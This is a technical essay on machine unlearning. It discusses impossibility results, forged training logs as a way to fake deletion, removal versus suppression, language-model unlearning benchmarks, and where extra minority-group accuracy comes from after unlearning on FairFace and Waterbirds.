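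If both models were within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they could be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart. The lower bound on the distance between them eventually exceeds $4\varepsilon$, and from then on at least one of them must be more than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained model.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, so it doesn't rule out that both models come close to the target early on. In the one-parameter example, the models' predictions after 50 steps are about 118 and 130, while the correct label is 1. Gradient ascent on a squared loss has no natural stopping point, so it would carry even a single model far from any retrained one. Yu, He and colleagues acknowledge that engineers avoid long unlearning runs because such runs ruin the model, and they used experiments to study the first few steps.

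They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets: general instructions, questions about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The researchers then unlearned the refusals in one pass through that dataset. The table shows how far gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of the refusals, depending on when the model had learned them:

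| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

In the smallest Llama model, the refusals became about 2,700 times less likely if they had come first, but only 1.2 times less likely if they had come last. In the largest Qwen model, refusals that had come last even became more likely. (The 13B and 14B models unlearned with half the learning rate, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the others.)

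The researchers also tried NPO, which lowers an answer's probability less strongly once the answer has become unlikely compared with the original model, and SimNPO, a version without that comparison. Refusals learned last were the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The order of learning also affected other abilities. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed between orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 points for Qwen 14B.

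Another experiment tested whether forgetting one wording of an answer also removed a similar one. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned a refusal and two wordings of a harmful answer for each of 40 dangerous requests, in six orders. The researchers then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four orders, only that wording became much less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned that wording first, the similar wording became less likely too.

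The main experiment's design is useful because all four orders have the same retraining target. Removing the refusals always leaves the same three datasets in the same order. The model saved just before the refusals in the "last" order had trained on those three datasets, so it could have served as the retrained model, but Yu, He and colleagues did not compare the unlearned models with it. Their results show that the four models cannot all match retraining, but not how close any of them came.

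They limit their claim to local methods. SCRUB, SalUn, L1-sparse and MIU also train on the retained set, so the theorem does not apply to them and cannot explain their results on FairFace. Adding a training step on the retained set to the linear example shows why this matters. The difference between the models then follows

$$\Delta_t=(I+M_F-M_R)\,\Delta_{t-1},$$

where $M_R$ is the corresponding matrix for the retained examples. With small steps, the models move closer together in every direction where $M_R$ outweighs $M_F$. This doesn't guarantee a match with retraining, but the two models no longer have to diverge.

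Yu, He and colleagues conclude that no method can be local, ignore the order of training and also match retraining. This is a good reason to use retained data or keep records of how a model trained. It is a weaker reason to stop defining unlearning by retraining, because the proof shows that certain methods fail to match a retrained model, not that there is no such model to match.

### The same parameters from different data

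Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even if a model matched a retrained one in every parameter, the match would not prove that its owner had removed anything.

Neural networks usually train on small batches of examples, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient. If the gradients for one parameter are 1, 3 and 8 in one batch and 2, 4 and 6 in another, both average 4 and change the parameter equally. A dishonest company could use this to *forge* a record of training without the deleted example:

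1. Take the log of the original training run, which lists every batch and the model after every step.
2. Find the batches that contain the deleted example.
3. For each one, sample many batches from the retained set and pick the one that produces the most similar update.
4. Put the new batches in the log and leave the model unchanged.

An auditor can check the log by repeating its steps. If $g(\theta_i,\tilde B_i)$ is the model that results from training $\theta_i$ on the listed batch $\tilde B_i$, the auditor accepts the step when

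$$\big\|\theta_{i+1}-g(\theta_i,\tilde B_i)\big\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. If the replacement batches give results within this tolerance, the log passes, and the company appears to have retrained a model that it left unchanged.

Large batches make forgery easier because their averages vary less. Let $\mu$ be the average result of a training step, $\sigma^2$ now the total variance when a step uses a single example, and $b$ the batch size. Then

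$$\Pr\big[\|g(\theta,B)-\mu\|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a batch of 1,000 examples is within 0.1 of the average at least 90% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 at least 99% of the time. Two batches close to the average are also close to each other. Thudi and colleagues extend this to whole logs of limited length and show that the chance of a successful forgery approaches one as the batches grow.

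They tested the idea with a small network, LeNet-5, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, replacing an update introduced an error of around one millionth. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below one ten-thousandth.

If unlearning only means having parameters that could have come from the retained set, a company can sometimes unlearn by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the finished model, and that an auditor must verify which procedure the company ran. Verifying the calculation would not be enough, because the company could carry out the steps correctly on forged batches. The auditor would also need some control over where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) verifies the procedure with zero-knowledge proofs, which let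 a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known ways of forging.

The argument is strongest against definitions based on a single model. Ginart and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparing how likely two procedures are to produce each model. Genuine retraining could have drawn the forged batches, but that particular sequence would have been very unlikely, so the forged log is weak evidence about the whole distribution. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could also change how often each batch comes up until the distributions match. But this changes the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods, such as the one from Guo and colleagues, give rigorous guarantees, as long as someone checks that the company used them.

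Later work also questions whether a forgery would survive a careful audit. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps on several kinds of network to measure the ordinary variation from hardware and software. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor with a strict enough tolerance would catch them. A forger could look for batches that reproduce the update exactly, but those batches would also have to contain only valid examples, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such batches may be computationally infeasible.

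Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare a suitable replacement is. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of inputs whose gradients lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original's shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is now the number of values in an input and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the input barely changes the gradient. If $d-r$ is 20, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the volume ten billion times smaller. A forger would need very unusual data, which a statistical test could in principle detect. Thudi and colleagues managed with ordinary images because they accepted a larger error.

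If two people contributed the same photograph and one asks for its deletion, the company can swap one copy for the other with no error, so no error tolerance can rule out the swap. The replies also assume that the auditor has the full training log. Someone who sees only the finished model still can't tell which data produced it.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls retraining-based definitions "generally not auditable". It proposes a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test on a model's outputs. But retraining remains the standard behind this test, because the paper justifies the condition partly by proving that the condition, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning relative to a retrained model.

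De Min and colleagues trained the models themselves and know which ones used the deleted faces, so forged claims about the training data are not a concern for the FairFace results. They need to find out how much influence the deleted faces still have.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

A company that can't afford to retrain a large language model may not have complete records of the model's training data. Many requests to make a language model "forget" don't identify any data to remove. For example, a company that wants its model to stop helping people make weapons has no list of documents whose removal would achieve this.

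Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish the goal of *removal*, which is to eliminate the influence of particular training examples, from the goal of *suppression*, which is to make certain outputs less likely. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

They illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it resembles a model retrained without them. But the data did contain personal photographs of the character, for example from Disney World, and the generator can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its output is therefore not evidence that the copyrighted images influenced it. Conversely, a filter that blocks such pictures must be able to recognise Mickey Mouse, so the system as a whole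 has to keep information about him.

Retraining also requires someone to decide what to delete. To make a model forget Spiderman, an engineer could remove the copyrighted images they find, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remain. Removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would delete far too much. Safety requests can be just as hard to define, since a model might derive the formula for a toxic molecule from high-school chemistry. Each choice of forget set produces a different retrained model, and the request "forget Spiderman" doesn't specify which one is right.

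Bogen and colleagues also warn against using a retrained model to settle copyright disputes. If a model retrained without an artist's work still produces a similar picture, a company might argue that the work did not cause the original output, but copies of the work or pictures derived from it may have stayed in the data. If the retrained model produces a different picture, that is stronger evidence that the work did cause the original output, but it is not conclusive, because two models trained on the same data can also produce different pictures.

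### What the language-model benchmarks measure

The difference between removal and suppression also affects how researchers test language models. Yoon and colleagues compare four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main measurements | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | A defined set of questions and answers about fictitious authors | Probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones | Yes |
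| MUSE | A defined set of training texts | Repetition of the text, knowledge of its contents, privacy leakage and three other criteria | For privacy leakage, but not for repetition or knowledge |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | Fill-in-the-blank and other questions, membership attacks and adversarial prompts | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

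TOFU comes closest to the definition of unlearning as a match with retraining. For each question, it calculates the probability the model assigns to the correct answer relative to incorrect ones. It then tests statistically whether the values from the unlearned and retrained models could have come from the same distribution. Some later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained model, and count unlearning as successful if the model no longer gives the correct answers.

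MUSE compares the results of membership inference attacks on the unlearned and retrained models. For repetition and knowledge, however, it uses ROUGE, which scores how much of the reference text an answer reproduces, and counts a lower score as better forgetting.

Treating a lower ROUGE score as better forgetting can favor the wrong model. Suppose a retrained model is asked about a deleted article, gives a partly correct answer from other sources, and scores 0.30. One unlearned model gives a similar answer and scores 0.31, while another refuses to answer and scores 0.02. The model that refuses ranks higher, although the other unlearned model is much closer to the retrained one.

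RWKU and WMDP are useful for measuring suppression, but they cannot show that a model has lost the influence of particular training data. WMDP doesn't define a forget set to leave out of retraining. WMDP may also miss some of the danger it is meant to measure. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user can put missing information into a prompt and ask the model to reason about it, which a multiple-choice test doesn't capture.

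### Keeping the definition and naming a substitute

Yoon and colleagues respond to these problems by restricting the term "machine unlearning" to cases where someone specifies the data to remove and aims to match a model retrained without that data. Making an answer less likely would be called suppression, replacing a fact would be knowledge editing, and teaching a model to decline a request would be refusal training. They consider all three worthwhile but would judge each by its own aim.

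In their view, the difficulty of retraining doesn't change what it means to remove data. If a company can't retrain its model, it should state which substitute it uses and what that substitute leaves out. They suggest three:

- If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, repeat only that stage without it.
- Retrain smaller models to study the effect of the deletion.
- Use the last version of the model saved before the forget set entered training.

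Yoon and colleagues also answer the objection that a retrained model may be a bad product. It might invent answers to questions about the deleted data, or answer them correctly because the same information also appears in the retained set. They accept that both can happen, but say that an unlearned model should then behave the same way. If a company wants the model not to answer such questions, it is adding a rule about behaviour to the request for deletion.

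The definition is also stricter than a test of whether the model repeats the deleted data. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains its model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission. Suppose the model then solves 60% of new problems but would have solved only 45% without those solutions. An unlearned model that refuses the original questions but still solves 60% of new ones has kept the benefit of the deleted data. To detect this, an evaluator must compare the unlearned model with a retrained one on new problems. Yoon and colleagues also recommend checking whether further training restores the deleted material more easily than in a retrained model.

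Critics might prefer to keep "unlearning" as a broad term and add labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided that researchers support a claim about data by comparing the model with a retrained one or a stated substitute. This would keep the definition clear, but it wouldn't make the substitutes accurate. In the experiments by Yu, He and colleagues, the version of the model saved just before training on the refusals is an exact reference if the refusals came last. If they came first, that version has also missed the training on instructions, fictitious authors and mathematics, so it would differ from a properly retrained model for reasons unrelated to the refusals.

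## Where the extra minority-group accuracy comes from

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one shows how much extra accuracy it has, but not where that accuracy came from. De Min and colleagues attribute SCRUB's 25-point lead over retraining on FairFace's minority groups to incomplete forgetting. Such a lead could have at least four sources:

- Memory of the deleted faces: the model still recognises the particular photographs it trained on.
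- Group knowledge: the deleted faces taught the model something that also helps it with other members of the group.
- Better use of the retained data: the unlearning method trains on the remaining faces for longer than retraining does, or samples them more often.
- A side effect: the unlearning update happens to help the group, for example by weakening a misleading cue.

### Which sources count as incomplete forgetting

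The retraining definition covers any influence that a model has only because it trained on the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe two forms of it. *Self-influence* is the memorisation score from Feldman's theory, which measures how much training on an example helps the model classify that same example. *Cross-influence*, which Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025, measures how much training on example $i$ helps with a different example $j$:

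$$\mathrm{xinf}(i,j)=\Pr_{\theta\sim A(D)}\big[f_\theta(x_j)=y_j\big]-\Pr_{\theta\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}\big[f_\theta(x_j)=y_j\big].$$

If 60% of models predict a stranger's age correctly when trained with portrait $i$, and 55% do when trained without it, the portrait's cross-influence on the stranger is 0.05.

The model's memory of the deleted faces is self-influence, and what it learned from them about the group is cross-influence. A model retrained without those faces has neither, so both count as incomplete forgetting, even though knowledge about the group need not identify anyone. Triantafillou and colleagues note that removing examples with high cross-influence should make the model worse on other examples too.

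They call this task "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept. People who withdraw their photographs are asking for untraining. The model may keep everything it can learn about the group from the retained faces, and should lose only what it learned from the deleted ones.

Extra accuracy that comes from better use of the retained data therefore doesn't count as leftover influence. Reweighted retraining, for example, raises the group's accuracy without training on any deleted face. Extra accuracy that is a side effect of the unlearning update doesn't count either, although the deleted faces may shape that update. In both cases the unlearned model still differs from the retrained one, but not because it failed to forget.

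| Source of the extra accuracy | Deleted faces | New faces from the group | Incomplete forgetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the deleted faces | Higher | About the same | Yes |
| Group knowledge | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Better use of the retained data | Higher | Higher | No |
| Side effect | Usually higher | Higher | No |

The FairFace results suggest that when most of a group's faces are deleted, what the model should lose is mostly knowledge about the group as a whole. When 90% of the group's faces were deleted, retraining lowered accuracy by 39.0 points on those faces and by 31.9 points on new faces from the group, which no model had trained on. The loss on new faces was therefore about four-fifths of the loss on deleted faces. When 10% were deleted, the losses were 7.5 and 2.6 points, so the loss on new faces was only about a third of the loss on deleted faces.

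### Subtracting group accuracy from forget accuracy

Memory of particular faces should help a model with those faces and not with strangers, so an evaluator can look for it by subtracting one accuracy from the other:

$$\text{difference}=\mathrm{Acc}_F(\theta)-\mathrm{Acc}_{T_g}(\theta).$$

De Min and colleagues don't report this difference, but it can be calculated from their averages. The next table gives it for FairFace at the 90% share, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. None of the unlearning methods used reweighted sampling.

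| Model | Forget accuracy | Group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 (2.1) | 69.0 (2.8) | 8.5 |
| Plain retraining | 38.5 (1.8) | 37.1 (2.1) | 1.4 |
| Reweighted retraining | 53.6 (1.2) | 53.9 (0.7) | −0.3 |
| SalUn | 46.5 (6.2) | 42.8 (4.9) | 3.7 |
| SCRUB | 52.7 (4.4) | 48.7 (4.9) | 4.0 |
| L1-sparse | 57.1 (2.1) | 51.0 (1.9) | 6.1 |
| MIU | 64.4 (2.5) | 56.8 (2.6) | 7.6 |

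All four unlearned models have a larger difference than either retrained model, as they would if they still retained information about some deleted faces. For MIU and L1-sparse, the difference is about three times the standard deviation of either accuracy. For SCRUB and SalUn, it is smaller than both standard deviations, so these two results are weak evidence on their own. The standard deviation of the difference itself is unknown, but it could be fairly small because a run with high accuracy on the deleted faces probably has high accuracy on the new ones too.

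The two smaller deletion shares give similar results:

| Model | Difference at 10% | Difference at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Plain retraining | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Reweighted retraining | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| SalUn | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| SCRUB | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| L1-sparse | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| MIU | 10.9 | 8.6 |

At all three shares, every unlearned model has a larger difference than the plain retrained model, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the twelve results are not independent, because all the methods at a given share start from the same original models and are compared with the same retrained ones.

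The retrained models also provide a check on the test. Their group accuracy ranges from 37% to 71%, but the difference between their accuracy on deleted and new faces always lies between −0.9 and 2.7 points. The two sets of faces therefore seem about equally hard, and higher group accuracy alone doesn't increase the difference.

The test is much less informative about the other three sources, since all of them can raise both accuracies. At the 90% share, SCRUB exceeded plain retraining by 14.2 points in forget accuracy and 11.6 points in group accuracy. Memory of particular faces accounts for perhaps 2.6 points of the excess in forget accuracy. The remaining 11.6 points could come from group knowledge, which would be incomplete forgetting, or from better use of the retained faces, which would not.

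A difference near zero doesn't prove that a method has forgotten the deleted faces, either. SalUn's wrong labels and SCRUB's forgetting passes can both lower forget accuracy without removing the memorized information. On Waterbirds at the 90% share, SCRUB's forget accuracy was below that of plain retraining, but its accuracy on new pictures of waterbirds on land was lower still, at 25.1%. SCRUB did 5.6 points better on the deleted pictures than on new ones, while the retrained model did 0.4 points worse. This result is only suggestive because there were only about 50 deleted pictures.

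De Min and colleagues observe that forget and group accuracy are strongly correlated after unlearning, and take this as a sign that the methods unlearned the forget set properly. But two accuracies can be strongly correlated while staying eight points apart. Across the original model, the plain retrained model and the four unlearned models at the 90% share, the correlation is above 0.99, even though the original model has forgotten nothing.

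#### Where the test doesn't work

On CelebA, the test has almost nothing to detect. The original model had trained on every deleted portrait, but at the 50% share it classified 41.9% of the deleted blond men correctly and 40.6% of new ones. A model could therefore remember all the deleted portraits without the test showing it. De Min and colleagues attribute the similar accuracies to good generalisation, meaning that the model does about as well on new pictures as on its training pictures.

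An evaluator could use the retrained model's difference, −3.1 points, as the baseline instead of zero. The range between no forgetting and retraining would then be 4.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of SalUn's forget accuracy alone (7.7). *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends reporting how far the original and retrained models differ on the forget set and on unseen variants of it before scoring any method, which would reveal this problem early.

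The test can't settle the 25-point lead on FairFace's minority groups either, because De Min and colleagues give no forget accuracy for them.

### MIU and its calibration term

De Min and colleagues attribute MIU's high forget accuracy on FairFace not to poor unlearning but to its calibration term, the part that keeps the relation between features and groups close to the original model's. To support this, they ran MIU at the 50% share with different parts switched off:

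| Version of MIU | Forget accuracy | Group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without calibration or reweighting | 63.1 (1.6) | 59.2 (1.9) | 3.9 |
| With calibration | 74.7 (1.2) | 66.1 (4.4) | 8.6 |
| With calibration and reweighting | 71.6 (2.8) | 70.3 (1.6) | 1.3 |

In the experiment, the calibration term raised accuracy on the deleted faces (forget accuracy) by 11.6 points, but accuracy on new faces from the same group (group accuracy) by only 6.9. If the term only restored the model's ability to recognise the group, both should have risen equally. The 4.7-point gap could mean that calibration also brings back some memory of the deleted faces, though group accuracy varied enough between runs that chance could explain much of the gap.

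Without the calibration term, MIU was still 5.3 points more accurate than plain retraining on the deleted faces, so the term also can't explain that gain. On new faces the two were nearly equal, at 59.2% for MIU and 58.7% for retraining. Group knowledge, better use of the retained data or a general side effect should have raised accuracy on new faces as well.

Adding reweighting reduced the difference between accuracy on deleted faces and on new ones to 1.3 points, close to the −0.3 of reweighted retraining, so at this deletion share there is little sign that the model still memorizes particular faces after the full method. There is such a sign at the 10% share, where MIU with reweighting classified 82.3% of the deleted faces and 71.2% of new ones correctly, a difference of 11.1 points, with standard deviations of only 1.3 and 0.5. Its accuracy on the deleted faces was even higher than the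 original model's 79.2%. At the 90% share the difference was 3.6 points.

Identifying the term that raises accuracy also doesn't show which data the model learned the restored knowledge from. The calibration term compares MIU with the original model, which learned about the group partly from the deleted faces. Even if calibration had raised both accuracies equally, the gain could have come from knowledge of the group that a retrained model would lack.

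Another result partly supports De Min and colleagues. When they removed the ordinary classification loss on retained faces, forget accuracy rose to 87.1% and group accuracy to 81.1%. Leftover influence alone cannot explain these scores, because they are higher than the original model's 79.0% and 71.2%. The model may have answered "20 to 29" more often, since its accuracy on the retained set fell to 59.1%. An unlearning method can thus raise a group's accuracy through a side effect, even when the model has become worse overall.

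### Shortcut unlearning

Some researchers use unlearning to make models treat groups more equally. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's bias, then unlearns the most harmful ones. Aylapuram (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, reports that unlearning reduced differences between groups on three image datasets, including a gender bias in detecting smiles on CelebA. Unlearning done for other reasons might therefore have the same effect.

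Kwon and colleagues call one possible explanation *shortcut unlearning*. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds training data appear against water, so a model can learn to use water as a shortcut for identifying them. When an engineer tries to make the model forget waterbirds, the easiest change may be to stop relying on the background. The model would still recognise the birds themselves, and it could get better at recognising the rare waterbirds on land, where the background had been misleading.

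To study this, they trained ResNet-50 classifiers for ten epochs on three biased datasets and then made them forget one whole class in a single epoch. For their main analysis they used NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forget set. They report that accuracy on the rare examples of the forgotten class rose after unlearning. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the background from the model's internal features. The probe's accuracy fell considerably after unlearning, which suggests that the features had lost information about the background. (The fall appears only in a graph, without a number.)

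Their main Waterbirds results look different. Kwon and colleagues report accuracy for the better-recognised group of waterbirds and the gap to the other group, so subtraction gives both. On the training pictures, their overall accuracies add up only if the better-recognised group is the waterbirds on water:

| Method | Training pictures, on water | Training pictures, on land | Test pictures, better group | Test pictures, worse group |
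|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NegGrad | 36.4 | 7.2 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| SalUn | 38.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 2.4 |
| CUPID | 7.3 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

CUPID is the method that Kwon and colleagues propose. (They say that 99.5% of the training examples matched the shortcut, but the Waterbirds figures fit about 95%, the proportion in the standard dataset.)

After NegGrad, the model still recognised more than a third of the training pictures of waterbirds on water, but only 7% of those of waterbirds on land. Kwon and colleagues say that models forget rare examples more readily. This is hard to reconcile with rising accuracy on them unless the rise is temporary or occurs only under some settings. The table therefore gives little reason to expect a finished unlearned model to do better on a rare group.

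Whole-class removal also differs from the FairFace experiments, where part of the group and its label remained and the target accuracy was well above zero.

Their Waterbirds experiment allows a rough check of the shortcut explanation. If unlearning had weakened the background shortcut, the models' answers should have depended less on the background. Equalized odds, where zero means no dependence, was 26.2 for the original model at the 50% share. After unlearning, it was 28.3 for MIU, 31.9 for SCRUB, 32.2 for L1-sparse and 38.7 for SalUn. All four models depended on the background more than the original did, and SCRUB was less accurate than the retrained model on new waterbirds on land. This is evidence against the shortcut explanation on that dataset, though a different cue could be involved on FairFace.

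A shortcut may also remain in a model that has stopped using it. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, adapted four unlearning methods, including SCRUB and SalUn, to remove the link between label and background while preserving the bird labels. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-recognised group rose from 11.8% for an ordinary model to between 20.6% and 38.9% after unlearning. These methods did not delete anyone's data, so the gains clearly show that unlearning updates can help a rare group.

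The background information was still there, however. Within each bird class, a linear probe identified the background 85.0% of the time in the ordinary model and 84.6% on average in the models that Lu and Ji tested. They then strengthened this information. For an image with features $h$ and true class $c$, they computed

$$h'=h+\beta\,u_c\,u_c^\top(h-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the class's features and $u_c$ is the direction, of length one, that separates its two backgrounds. With $\beta=2$, the part of $h-\mu_c$ that points along $u_c$ becomes three times as large. They passed $h'$ to the model's unchanged final layer.

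For the adapted version of NegGrad+, worst-group accuracy fell by 28.2 points, to about the level of the ordinary model. Among birds on an unusual background, the share that the model labelled by background rose from 49.6% to 86.5%. Strengthening a random direction instead changed almost nothing. These models had learned to rely less on the background without erasing information about it, whereas the probe of Kwon and colleagues suggests partial erasure. Either change could raise a rare group's accuracy.

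### The deletion floor

A model that has fully forgotten the deleted data can still predict them accurately if the retained data contain similar examples. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) studies this with models that predict the properties of crystals. Many crystals in such datasets share a structure and differ only in which elements they contain, so a model can often predict a deleted crystal's properties from similar crystals that were retained.

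They define the *deletion floor* as the average loss of retrained models on the deleted record $(x_f,y_f)$:

$$\Phi=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim A(R)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_f),y_f)\big].$$

A low floor means that even exact removal leaves the record easy to predict. Let $(x_r,y_r)$ be a retained relative. Then the error on the deleted record obeys

$$|f_\theta(x_f)-y_f|\le |f_\theta(x_r)-y_r|+|f_\theta(x_f)-f_\theta(x_r)|+|y_r-y_f| .$$

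Suppose the model's prediction for the relative is off by 0.02, its predictions for the two crystals differ by 0.03, and the crystals' true values differ by 0.01. The model's error on the deleted crystal is then at most 0.06, even though it never trained on that crystal.

In artificial data, the loss on a deleted record after retraining was much lower when even one similar record remained. Polat and colleagues generated 300 datasets for each family size, with 90 families of similar records in each dataset, and deleted one family member at a time. When the deleted record had no relatives, the median loss on it after retraining was 0.326 times the model's ordinary test loss. With one relative left, the figure was 0.041, about an eighth as much, and with 15 it was 0.020. Larger families also made the whole dataset larger, which could account for some of the fall, but the loss on isolated records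 stayed higher throughout.

The floor also limits how much a method may raise the error on deleted data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the floor is 0.1, a method that raises the average loss to 0.5 can satisfy the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition with $\delta=0$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 5\approx1.6$. Forcing a model to fail on a predictable record therefore makes it less like a retrained model.

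A low floor doesn't mean that the record had little influence, though. Polat and colleagues worked with 44,344 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database, and used ridge regression, a linear method for which they could calculate the effect of each deletion exactly. In this method, the error after deletion is

$$r_{-i}=\frac{\tilde r_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the error when the record is still included (with the penalty on large weights adjusted for the smaller dataset), and $h_i$ is the record's *leverage*, a measure of how strongly it pulls the prediction towards itself. If the error is 0.02 and the leverage is 0.5, deletion doubles the error to 0.04. That is still small, but half of it is due to the deletion.

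In a comparison of a simpler and a more flexible model on the same 200 deletions, the median squared error after retraining was 0.0324 for the simpler model and 0.0118 for the flexible one. But the flexible model's predictions changed about three times as much when a record was removed. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy after retraining would miss that the deleted records had mattered more to the flexible model.

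For FairFace, the deletion floor explains why a retrained model can recognise many faces it never trained on. It cannot by itself explain why an unlearned model is more accurate than the retrained one, because the related faces left in the training data help both models. Those faces contribute to the extra accuracy only if the unlearned model learns more from them than the retrained model does. Reweighted retraining shows that this is possible.

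Polat and colleagues also scored the original model as if it had been unlearned. In the simpler setting, its median loss on the deleted record was 0.932 times the retrained model's, compared with 0.930 after fine-tuning on the retained data. A reader who saw only the fine-tuning figure might credit fine-tuning with the close match to retraining, though the original model was already about as close.

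### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing comparison is to run the same unlearning method on a model that never trained on the forget set. If the group's accuracy rises anyway, the rise cannot come from leftover influence. For SCRUB, an experimenter would need four models:

1. a retrained model;
2. a retrained model that then goes through SCRUB's passes over the retained set, but not its forgetting passes;
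3. a retrained model that then goes through all of SCRUB, including the forgetting passes;
4. the original model after all of SCRUB.

SCRUB suits this design because its forgetting passes use the deleted images without their labels, so the third model never learns the correct answers for them. SalUn's wrong labels would reveal a little more about those answers.

Let $G_1$ to $G_4$ be the four models' accuracies on new faces from the group. The extra accuracy then splits into three parts:

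$$G_4-G_1=\underbrace{(G_2-G_1)}_{\text{retained data}}+\underbrace{(G_3-G_2)}_{\text{side effect}}+\underbrace{(G_4-G_3)}_{\text{group knowledge}} .$$

With $F_3$ and $F_4$ for forget accuracy, memory of the deleted faces is whatever advantage the fourth model has on them beyond its advantage on new faces:

$$\text{memory}=(F_4-F_3)-(G_4-G_3).$$

At the 90% share on FairFace, $G_1$ was 37.1% and $G_4$ was 48.7%. Suppose $G_2$ was 40% and $G_3$ was 42%. Extra training on the retained faces would then explain 2.9 of the 11.6 points, a side effect 2.0, and group knowledge from the deleted faces 6.7, so De Min and colleagues would be right about most of the excess. If $G_3$ were also 48.7%, they would be wrong about the group's accuracy, regardless of what information SCRUB left in the model about particular faces.

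Parts of this design appear in earlier work. Naderloui and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether an unlearned model had trained on a particular picture. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) recommends comparing a method with retraining and with a version of the method that leaves out the supposed cause of forgetting. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), which studies language models, the reference model is trained on the same data in the same order as the original, with only the forget set left out. Doing the same here would prevent differences in the order of the retained faces from affecting the result.

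The split would still be approximate, because SCRUB may act differently on a retrained model than on the original. An experimenter could check it by sorting the deleted faces by memorisation score, as *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) does with forgotten examples. Extra accuracy that comes from memory should be concentrated among the faces with high scores, while extra accuracy from group knowledge should also appear among faces the original model had barely memorised.

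To explain SCRUB's 25-point lead, an experimenter would have to test all four models on Middle Eastern people over 70 and Caucasian people aged 60 to 69, measuring forget accuracy as well as group accuracy. The test would also need many more new faces than the 32 or so implied by the published percentages.

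## Whether forgotten examples can be recovered when outputs match retraining

An unlearned model can match a retrained model's forget accuracy and still hold information about the deleted examples, because unlearning may only have changed how the model uses that information to choose a label. Experimenters can check for this with a *relearning test*, training the unlearned model a little further and measuring how much forget accuracy returns. They can also compare the internal features of the unlearned and retrained models.

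### Further training on retained pictures alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and then tried to make it forget 500 aeroplane images, a tenth of the class. They picked atypical images, which models usually misclassify unless trained on them. A model retrained without these images classified just under half of them correctly.

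The nine baseline methods tested included SCRUB, L1-sparse and random relabelling, which keeps giving the deleted pictures new random labels. Each method ran for 100 epochs, which took about 2.5 hours, compared with 3 hours for the original training. That is far more time than an engineer would normally allow.

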